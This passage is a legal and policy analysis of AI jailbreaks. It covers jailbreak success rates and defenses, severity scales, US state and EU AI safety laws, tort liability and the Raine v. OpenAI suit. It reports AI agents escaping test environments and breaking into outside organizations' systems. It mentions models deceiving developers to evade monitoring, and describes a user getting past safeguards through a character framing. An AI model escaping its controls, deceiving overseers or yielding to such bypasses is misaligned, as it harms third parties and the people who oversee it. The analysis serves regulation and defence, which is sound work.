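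More recent models still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. In results from November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra would be:

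1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 51%

An attacker would reach the same odds against Gemini 4 Neon in 12 attempts. In practice, attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and providers may close their accounts. A provider that notices repeated attempts can be much safer than its rate for a single attempt implies. This is a reason for the law to take monitoring into account as well as filters.

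### Why providers differ

The evidence suggests that robustness to jailbreaks depends more on a provider's effort than on its model's capability, so it may be fair to blame a provider for lacking it. Davies (2025), a researcher at the British institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every system they tried, though some took much longer than others. Within six months, some models went from resisting for ten minutes to resisting for seven hours. Scores on capability tests explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness, and Davies attributed the gains to engineering investment.

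Providers also concentrate their safeguards on particular dangers. Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get other harmful content. A court or regulator assessing a provider's safeguards should therefore examine the ones that cover the subject of the jailbreak, since an excellent biological filter is no evidence that the provider took care to prevent cyberattacks.

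DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that FAR.AI tested in May 2026, is at the other extreme. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A universal jailbreak published for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. It is hard to think of a standard of care that would excuse releasing a new model without fixing a publicly known jailbreak of this kind.

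### FAR.AI's minimum standard

Along with its results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards. A model meets it if no "known or readily discoverable" version of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection can reliably get practical help with the five dangerous subjects. The standard sets no target for how a provider achieves this, but Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defense:

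- filters on both requests and answers, which take the earlier conversation into account
- monitoring of the model's reasoning before it answers
- monitoring of the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer
- training the model to put the provider's instructions above the user's
- testing against combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones

The standard is based on defenses that other developers already use and have described publicly. Anthropic introduced its layered classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced similar defenses that July, so competitors had about a year to copy them before FAR.AI's test. This makes the standard attractive as a legal benchmark, because under Judge Hand's formula for negligence, a company has a weaker argument that a precaution was too burdensome if its rivals have been taking it for a year.

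Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. The performance of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol supports FAR.AI's view of what is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the repairs are easy. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving them from other teams, and a small provider might have nobody to move.

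A provider could also meet the standard and still break an outcome rule. FAR.AI is concerned with jailbreaks that work reliably, while a regulator enforcing export controls might care about a single answer that reached a prohibited person. The standard also doesn't cover evasion of identity or location checks. FAR.AI describes it as a floor, so failing it would be good evidence of carelessness, but a provider that met it would have only modest evidence that it took care.

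FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks improve. A law that referred to it would need to specify which version applied on the day of a bypass. Otherwise, a provider could be judged by a list of attacks published after the bypass happened.

### What stronger filters cost users

The simplest way to prevent jailbreaks is to refuse more requests, and Anthropic did some of this with Fable 5. Its classifiers divide requests about cybersecurity into four categories, according to Anthropic:

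| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defenses by breaking in with its permission | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, apart from errors |

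Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger "safety margin" than any earlier model, meaning that the classifiers block more harmless or low-risk requests as a precaution. The company expected the extra refusals to frustrate users but accepted this so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. The classifier it added after the June order increased false alarms further.

A small increase in a filter's false alarm rate can affect many people because attackers are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million cybersecurity requests a day, 100 of them from attackers, and a stricter filter raises the share of attackers' requests that it blocks from 90% to 99%. That stops nine more of them. If the filter also blocks another 1% of the harmless requests, it turns away about 10,000 of those. Whether the stricter filter is worthwhile depends on what the attackers could have done with answers to those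 nine requests. Blocking 10,000 harmless requests may be justified if it keeps someone from shutting down a hospital, but not if the attackers could have found the same software flaws with a free scanner.

The work lost when filters block legitimate requests should count as part of the burden in the negligence formula, even though users bear most of that loss. Some blocked requests come from people trying to secure their own systems, so overly strict filters may also make attacks easier. A regulator that looked only at successful jailbreaks would miss both the lost work and the weaker security.

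FAR.AI's comparison has the same gap. All 360 of its requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have earned a perfect result. An index launched on December 1, 2026 avoids this by also testing harmless requests on similar subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses the harmful requests with how often it answers the harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it may miss much of the disagreement over dual-use work, such as whether a model should help a professional tester break into a client's network.

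### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Since some jailbreaks are inevitable, a law could base a provider's liability on how serious each one is. It might exempt trivial ones, require providers to report moderate ones, and allow penalties only for those that give attackers dangerous new abilities. Officials had no agreed scale of severity when they issued the June order, but several groups have since proposed one.

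Anthropic has published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale it began working on in June. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise if it seems too low but can't reduce.

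CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic announced its plan. The two sets overlap considerably:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much skill and effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
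| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work only in one exchange, or also in long autonomous tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

CNAS's depth axis is a useful addition because a model that can carry out a long attack by itself is more dangerous than one that answers a single question. CNAS also covers dangers other than cyberattacks, but it doesn't explain how to combine the four judgments into a level, so Anthropic's draft is closer to something a regulator could apply.

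Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The breadth score would be zero if the technique worked only for that flaw. The other two scores would depend on how much skill the jailbreak required and whether it was public. Reviewers could then raise the total, since the draft mentions a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

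If someone used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero, and under the draft's rules a zero on that axis ends the scoring. The Fable 5 bypass that led to the June order would probably get the same score, since much weaker models could reproduce its exploit code. Under a law that required at least CJS-2 for liability, Anthropic would not have been liable for that bypass, provided the government accepted the company's tests.

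Measuring severity against existing tools is a reasonable way to estimate danger, but it could reduce a provider's liability because a competitor has weaker safeguards. Suppose a jailbroken Grok model can already write a certain kind of malware. A new jailbreak that gets the same malware from Claude might then add little to what attackers can do, so Anthropic would face less liability. If enough providers were careless, none of them would cross the threshold for liability. A law using such a scale should therefore specify whether competitors' jailbroken models count as existing tools.

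Adding up the scores can also misrank jailbreaks. A well-known jailbreak that gives beginners a little help with many tasks might outscore a secret one that gives experts a lot of help with a single task. Reviewers can correct this by raising the second score, but the more they rely on discretion, the harder it is for a provider to know in advance whether it has crossed a legal threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a framework in November 2026. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the framework rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* likewise looks for lessons in CVSS's two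 decades of use.

None of these scales would help with every kind of bypass. The hypothetical subscriber in an embargoed country may have caused the provider to violate the embargo by asking a harmless question from there. A jailbreak scale would give that no score, so a severity threshold makes sense only for rules about what a model reveals.

### Who should do the scoring

Providers have written most of the scales for scoring jailbreaks so far. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page shows that its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Providers know more than anyone else about how their safeguards fail, so it would be foolish to exclude them. But if a high score brought a penalty, providers that scored their own jailbreaks would have a reason to keep the scores low.

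Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this is already a problem even without a penalty, because providers like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. Providers often grade reports by unpublished rubrics, and a flaw that one company treats as critical may barely interest another. Some reports may get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

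They want providers to publish their rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals. Later, an outside clearinghouse would receive reports, score them consistently and coordinate repairs, as a center at the Software Engineering Institute has done for software flaws since 1988. Gleave's organization tests models for many developers and might benefit from more demand for outside testing. Still, the clearinghouse would have less at stake in any score than the provider whose model had failed.

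CNAS would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Testing other models is important because capability gain can't be measured on one model alone. The agencies may also know from secret intelligence what attackers can already do. However, the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order and also contains BIS. The same department could therefore judge a jailbreak's severity and then seek a penalty for it.

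Government scoring might also be secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models. Governments have good reasons to keep details of dangerous abilities private, but a provider can't plan around a liability threshold it isn't allowed to see.

A score that decides liability also has to be reproducible. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI tests, points out that organizations currently test models against different sets of attacks, which makes their claims hard to defend to auditors and regulators. It is working on a common classification of attacks to fix this. Its project is about testing models' robustness, but the same problem would arise if a provider and a regulator scored the same jailbreak differently.

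An independent body should probably assign the scores under a published scale, using evidence that the provider must supply and may contest. Lawmakers should still choose the level at which liability begins, because that is a decision about how much risk the public should accept. A provider that had reproduced a dangerous jailbreak would have to start fixing it without waiting for a decision on whether it was CJS-2 or CJS-3.

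## What do AI safety laws require when a safeguard fails?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, but none makes a jailbreak a violation in itself. The state laws penalize a developer that breaks its own published safety plan, misleads the public about its risks, or fails to report a disaster. EU law also requires providers to reduce serious risks, so a regulator can ask whether a provider's safeguards were good enough.

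*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin a year later. In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

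| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a jailbreak itself a violation? | No | No | No | No, but inadequate safeguards can be |
| Harm from a jailbreak that clearly requires a report | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California | One death, among other harms |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
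| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for damage to critical infrastructure, longer for other harms |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does good faith help? | Only against a charge of misleading the public | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, because a fine requires intent or negligence |

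### A safety plan the developer writes itself

The state laws apply to "frontier developers," companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the first threshold measures computing power rather than what a model can do, a dangerous model trained with less computing power would fall outside all three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

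A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies if so, and how it uses outsiders to test them. The framework covers only catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

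None of the three laws sets a minimum level of robustness. Each requires developers to comply with their own written commitments, which gives them a reason to promise little. If a company promises to "consider" outside testing, the state will struggle to prove that it broke that promise. New York tries to prevent this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

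*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Experience with jailbreaks partly supports this, because new attack methods like the British institute's could quickly make a list of filters required by law out of date. But lawmakers could avoid that problem by requiring a result instead of particular filters, as FAR.AI's minimum standard does.

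### Which bypasses a developer must report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident," and there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

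A user's jailbreak would normally fit only the second kind, which requires actual harm, whereas California requires reports of a deceptive model even before it hurts anyone. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would not have been reportable, since the only known result was a list of software flaws and some code.

Even a deadly jailbreak might not be reportable, because the text is unclear about when a catastrophic risk has materialized. Suppose a jailbroken model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills three people. The attorney general could argue that the risk materialized because the agent might have killed hundreds. The developer could answer that a catastrophe means more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and that three deaths don't meet either threshold.

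The rule on cyberattacks has an odder result. If a hacker jailbreaks a model and tells it to steal $2 billion from a bank's customers on its own, the theft falls within the definition, but it falls outside if the hacker supervises every step, because the model has then arguably had meaningful human oversight. The attorney general might reply that a jailbroken model is "evading the control" of its developer, but those words more naturally describe a model that escapes by itself.

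Under the laws, information that a model provides does not count as a catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion solves a problem with the jailbreak severity scales, because a developer can point to a textbook to show that the information was already available, but not to a competitor's poorly protected chatbot.

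New York nearly required much broader reporting. The original act's reportable incidents included the critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorized use of a frontier model, according to National Law Review. A serious jailbreak could plausibly have counted as either, and a foreigner's use of a model with a borrowed passport might have counted as unauthorized. The governor signed that version in December 2025 but had negotiated an amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley Rein. The amended act uses California's four kinds of incident. The new state office can still consider additional reporting requirements, so it might restore some of the original list by regulation.

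New York kept a faster reporting deadline than California, which gives developers 15 days from the day they discover an incident. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

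Few of these reports will reveal much about safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for future policy and urges California to collect enough information on serious incidents. At present, a developer could find a hundred universal jailbreaks in a year and have nothing to report because none led to a catastrophe. The reports states receive will be exempt from public records laws, although each state will publish an anonymized annual summary. Developers will therefore learn little about one another's failures, much as exporters learn little from BIS's private warning letters.

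### Penalties, good faith and verification

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but would not be fined for failing to. The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. For the largest providers it is negligible, and bad publicity may worry them more.

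A careful company gets only limited protection. A false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a provider might announce that nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its model while a researcher's report of one sits unread in its inbox. The provider may have believed the announcement, but whether the announcement was reasonable would depend on how the provider normally handles such reports.

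The laws make no similar exception for a developer that breaks its framework or misses a reporting deadline. A company is in breach even if an employee honestly forgets to run a promised test. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so an honest mistake might bring a smaller one, but the laws don't guarantee a reduction for taking care or self-reporting. BIS, by contrast, normally halves the base penalty for a company that reports itself.

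New York's act expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. A provider could use this to blame the user who jailbroke its model. That argument would not help a provider charged with failing to report the catastrophe, because the user had no duty to report it.

A state may have trouble discovering that a developer has broken its plan. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a particular problem for a law about conduct, because outsiders usually can't see whether a company ran the tests it promised.

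Illinois has gone furthest to fix this. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state to require an independent audit every year. From 2028, auditors will see unredacted documents and have to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer can pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. An auditor could catch a company that skipped its jailbreak tests. But auditors mainly check whether the company did what it promised, so a company that faithfully followed a weak plan could still pass.

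### Jailbroken and compliant, or secure and in breach

Suppose a large developer in California promises to have outsiders attack its safeguards before every release and to repair any universal jailbreak within a week, and it keeps both promises. A criminal finds a new jailbreak anyway and uses the model to write malware that causes $20 million in damage. The company has not violated SB 53, and it doesn't have to report the incident because the damage is far below $1 billion.

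The second developer makes the same promises but skips the outside tests to release its model sooner, then tells the public that it carried them out. Nobody ever jailbreaks the model, but the company has broken its framework and made a false statement, so the state could seek up to $2 million under SB 53 for the two violations. The law does not punish the first developer, even though its safeguards failed.

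That seems fair for these two companies, but the law leaves a gap. A third company could promise only to review its safeguards from time to time, do so, and then release a model that still falls to a jailbreak published months earlier, as DeepSeek's model did. The company might be found negligent in a lawsuit, but it could well be compliant with SB 53.

The outcome still matters because a catastrophe creates a duty to report, and a well-publicized jailbreak may lead the attorney general to ask whether the developer followed its plan. A jailbreak would also be a violation if the developer had promised that nobody would ever achieve one, but such a promise would be unwise given FAR.AI's results.

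### What the EU requires

The AI Act sets stricter duties for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk," broadly the most capable ones. They have to test their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user might, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. The third company above could be in breach of these duties, because its model's weakness to an old jailbreak, though not a violation in itself, would be good evidence that the company had failed to reduce a known risk. The code of practice more specifically calls for safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaking, but how robust that is remains open to argument.

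The Commission can fine such a provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must consider any commitments the provider made under the code. Of the four laws, this one is closest to the negligence standard. A careful provider would have a real defense if the jailbreak was unforeseeable. Fines for a careless provider could be far higher than in the United States. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for one violation.

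The EU also requires reports about much smaller harms. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes, which Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists as:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

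The provider would clearly have to report the three deaths from the nerve agent, and probably the $20 million of malware damage. Because indirect causes count, the fact that a criminal used the model to cause the harm would not excuse the provider from reporting it.

However, this definition refers to incidents involving an AI "system," such as a finished chatbot, while Article 55 of the Act places the reporting duty on the provider of the underlying "model." If a user jailbreaks a shop's customer service chatbot, which runs on another company's model, and somebody dies as a result, the incident involves the shop's system, but the model's provider has the duty to report. The Act doesn't explain how to apply a definition written for systems to models.

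In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, but it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty on model providers. On November 4, the Commission published a separate reporting template for models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, providers can use the template to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and its fields match the information required by the code. Providers therefore know what to include in a report, but the template cannot change the Act's definition, so a provider and the Commission could still disagree about whether an incident was reportable.

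act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that under the code a full report covers any failure or circumvention of the provider's safeguards, which would include a jailbreak. The report also covers patterns the provider noticed while monitoring the model that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Both can come after the initial report, which is sensible because a provider may need weeks to work out how somebody got past its filters. The provider only has to report what it knows at the time.

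Under EU law, a jailbreak that harms nobody is not a serious incident, even if it is universal. The EU would learn about these near misses only after a serious incident had occurred. Like California, the EU relies on the provider to find and fix such jailbreaks and is not told about each one, although EU law gives the Commission more power to check.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

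The Commission may soon open its first cases under these rules, over AI agents that left test environments during the summer of 2026 and broke into other organizations' computers. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's models exploited vulnerabilities to escape from cybersecurity tests in July, then entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. These were not jailbreaks, because no user had tricked either company's model into breaking in.

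Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiries in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of the Euronews report, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Formal proceedings could begin in December, though the decision may be delayed until January. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still studying the companies' answers.

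Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers what the companies were doing. A provider could rarely use that argument after a jailbreak, because users mostly jailbreak models already on the market. The Commission could therefore lose these cases but keep its powers over jailbreaks. If it wins, its view of adequate security and monitoring would probably influence how it judges providers whose users bypass safeguards.

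### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but several proposals are circulating. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that an early one, the draft Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws in requiring published frameworks and incident reports, but raises the maximum penalty to $1 million per day. A federal regulator could therefore seek $30 million for a month's delay, while California might get $1 million.

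Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, has a similar penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day and would let state attorneys general help enforce it. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, from 15 days in the earlier draft. The bill's most important difference from the state laws is outside verification. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed organizations to assess whether their safeguards and other measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its plan, while a verifier under FRONTIER would also judge whether the plan worked, and could fail a company that followed a weak plan and left its model easy to jailbreak.

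Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reported in October that the bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't affect their independence.

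Under that threshold, the government would have struggled to justify an order like the one it issued in June, because officials would have had to show that Fable 5 could contribute to a catastrophe. A jailbreak that found a few minor flaws would have been poor evidence of that. Anthropic benefits from such a limit, but it is reasonable for a power as drastic as blocking a model. The same threshold would be too high for reporting, because officials need to hear about a dangerous jailbreak before it can kill 50 people.

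On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill they are still drafting. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger." The sponsors promise due process, which Legion LegalTech's lawyer complained was missing in June.

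Jacobs justified the bill by pointing to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, the same kind of incident that interests the Commission. If the drafters define a reportable incident with only those events in mind, they could leave out jailbreaks, as California did. New York's original list would be a better model, perhaps with a severity threshold for jailbreaks so that officials don't receive thousands of trivial reports.

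Federal legislation could also displace the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as setting minimum requirements that states could add to. If Congress passes it in that form, New York could require developers to report serious jailbreaks even if the federal law did not.

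## Would a court hold a provider liable for harm done through a jailbreak?

A US court might hold a provider liable for harm done through a jailbreak if the provider had been careless about a danger it could have foreseen. The victim would also have to prove that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the harm. Some lawyers want providers held liable even when they were careful, but US courts seem unlikely to adopt that rule without new legislation.

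Families of people who died are now testing these questions in suits against OpenAI. In the best-known case, the company says a teenager got around its safeguards. The rulings discussed here deal with procedure or with whether a claim can go forward, so the accounts of what ChatGPT did in each case are still allegations.

### Duty, breach and causation

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model and gets it to write a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. The worm shuts down a warehouse's cooling system, and $2 million of food spoils. The criminal has disappeared, so the warehouse owner sues the provider for negligence.

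The owner first has to show that the provider owed it a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, so the owner doesn't have to be a customer. The owner never agreed to the provider's terms of use, so the provider can't rely on any liability limit in them.

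The next step is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. Under Judge Hand's formula, reasonable care requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a provider already has some safeguards, a court should compare the cost of adding another with the harm that the added safeguard would prevent.

For example, a provider might face a 3% chance each year of a jailbreak that causes $500 million in damage. A filter costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 2%, avoiding an expected $5 million in damage a year, so leaving it out is negligent. A second filter at the same price would cut the chance only to 1.8%, avoiding an expected $1 million a year. A reasonable provider can omit it, even though a jailbreak may then succeed. Nobody knows the real probabilities this precisely, and juries rarely do the arithmetic, but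 the example shows why negligence law doesn't require complete robustness.

Causation could be the hardest part to prove. The worm's code may not show that an AI model wrote it, let alone which one. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She never learns that AI was involved.

Even with the provider's logs, the owner would have to show that the provider's carelessness caused the damage. If the provider skipped its jailbreak tests but those tests would have missed this technique, skipping them didn't cause the damage. The provider could also argue that the criminal would have obtained the same worm elsewhere. Anthropic could have made that argument about the Fable 5 bypass.

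### The user's deliberate misuse

The provider will argue that only the criminal caused the damage. Courts call a third party's act of this kind an intervening cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. That is difficult for an AI provider to claim, because many experts and several leading providers have publicly warned about serious misuse.

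Having a safeguard makes it harder for a provider to claim that it could not have foreseen the misuse. A provider builds a malware filter because it expects some people to ask for malware, and it tests for jailbreaks because it expects some people to try them. If the filter fails and somebody launches an attack, that attack is the kind of harm the provider built the filter to prevent.

The provider might argue that it could not have foreseen the particular jailbreak technique. This argument is more useful for contesting breach than for contesting foreseeability, because courts usually consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. On breach, the provider can argue that it may take every reasonable precaution and still miss a technique that nobody has seen before.

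Some courts would reject the suit even if the misuse was foreseeable. Some have shielded gun manufacturers in similar circumstances, partly because they thought liability would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. Each state has its own tort law, and states have disagreed about gun makers' liability for mass shootings. A suit over the same worm could therefore go to trial in one state and be quickly dismissed in another.

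### Evidence of carelessness

If the warehouse owner's case survives, the jury will decide whether the provider took enough care. Most of the relevant evidence will be in the provider's own files:

| Evidence | Helps the victim if | Helps the provider if |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from red teams (testers who attack the model as a hostile user would) | They described the weakness and managers released the model anyway | Skilled testers looked for such weaknesses and found none |
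| Known flaws | The provider ignored a researcher's warning | It fixed the flaw and tested the fix against variations |
| Industry custom | Competitors already used a filter that would have stopped the attack | Its defenses were as good as its competitors' or better |
| Speed of response | The jailbreak kept working for weeks after the provider learned of it | It blocked the technique and closed the accounts involved within days |

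Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. A victim could point to FAR.AI's minimum standard, although a court might hesitate to treat a standard published in July 2026 as an established custom. If a provider violates a statute written to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, a court may treat the violation as conclusive evidence of negligence.

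A quick response helps only with harm that comes after the provider learns of the jailbreak. If the worm reached the warehouse on the first day, a repair on the third doesn't show that the provider was careful beforehand. US courts also don't normally let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of negligence, because companies would then have a reason to leave dangerous flaws alone until the trial was over.

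### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they say that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over the product's design and one over a failure to warn, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and harm that Adam could have sued over if he had lived.

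The family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI was already using technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). If the family can prove the second allegation, it would be strong evidence of breach, because OpenAI could hardly call a precaution impractical if it was already taking it for another purpose.

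OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

The company also blamed the way he had used the product. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's list of possible causes: "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use." PC Gamer quotes the company as saying in the filing that such use contributed to the harm "directly and proximately," which are legal terms for causation.

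Part of this defense is that Adam bypassed OpenAI's safeguards by pretending his questions were about a character. According to the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI considers this a violation of its terms, which forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations." The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

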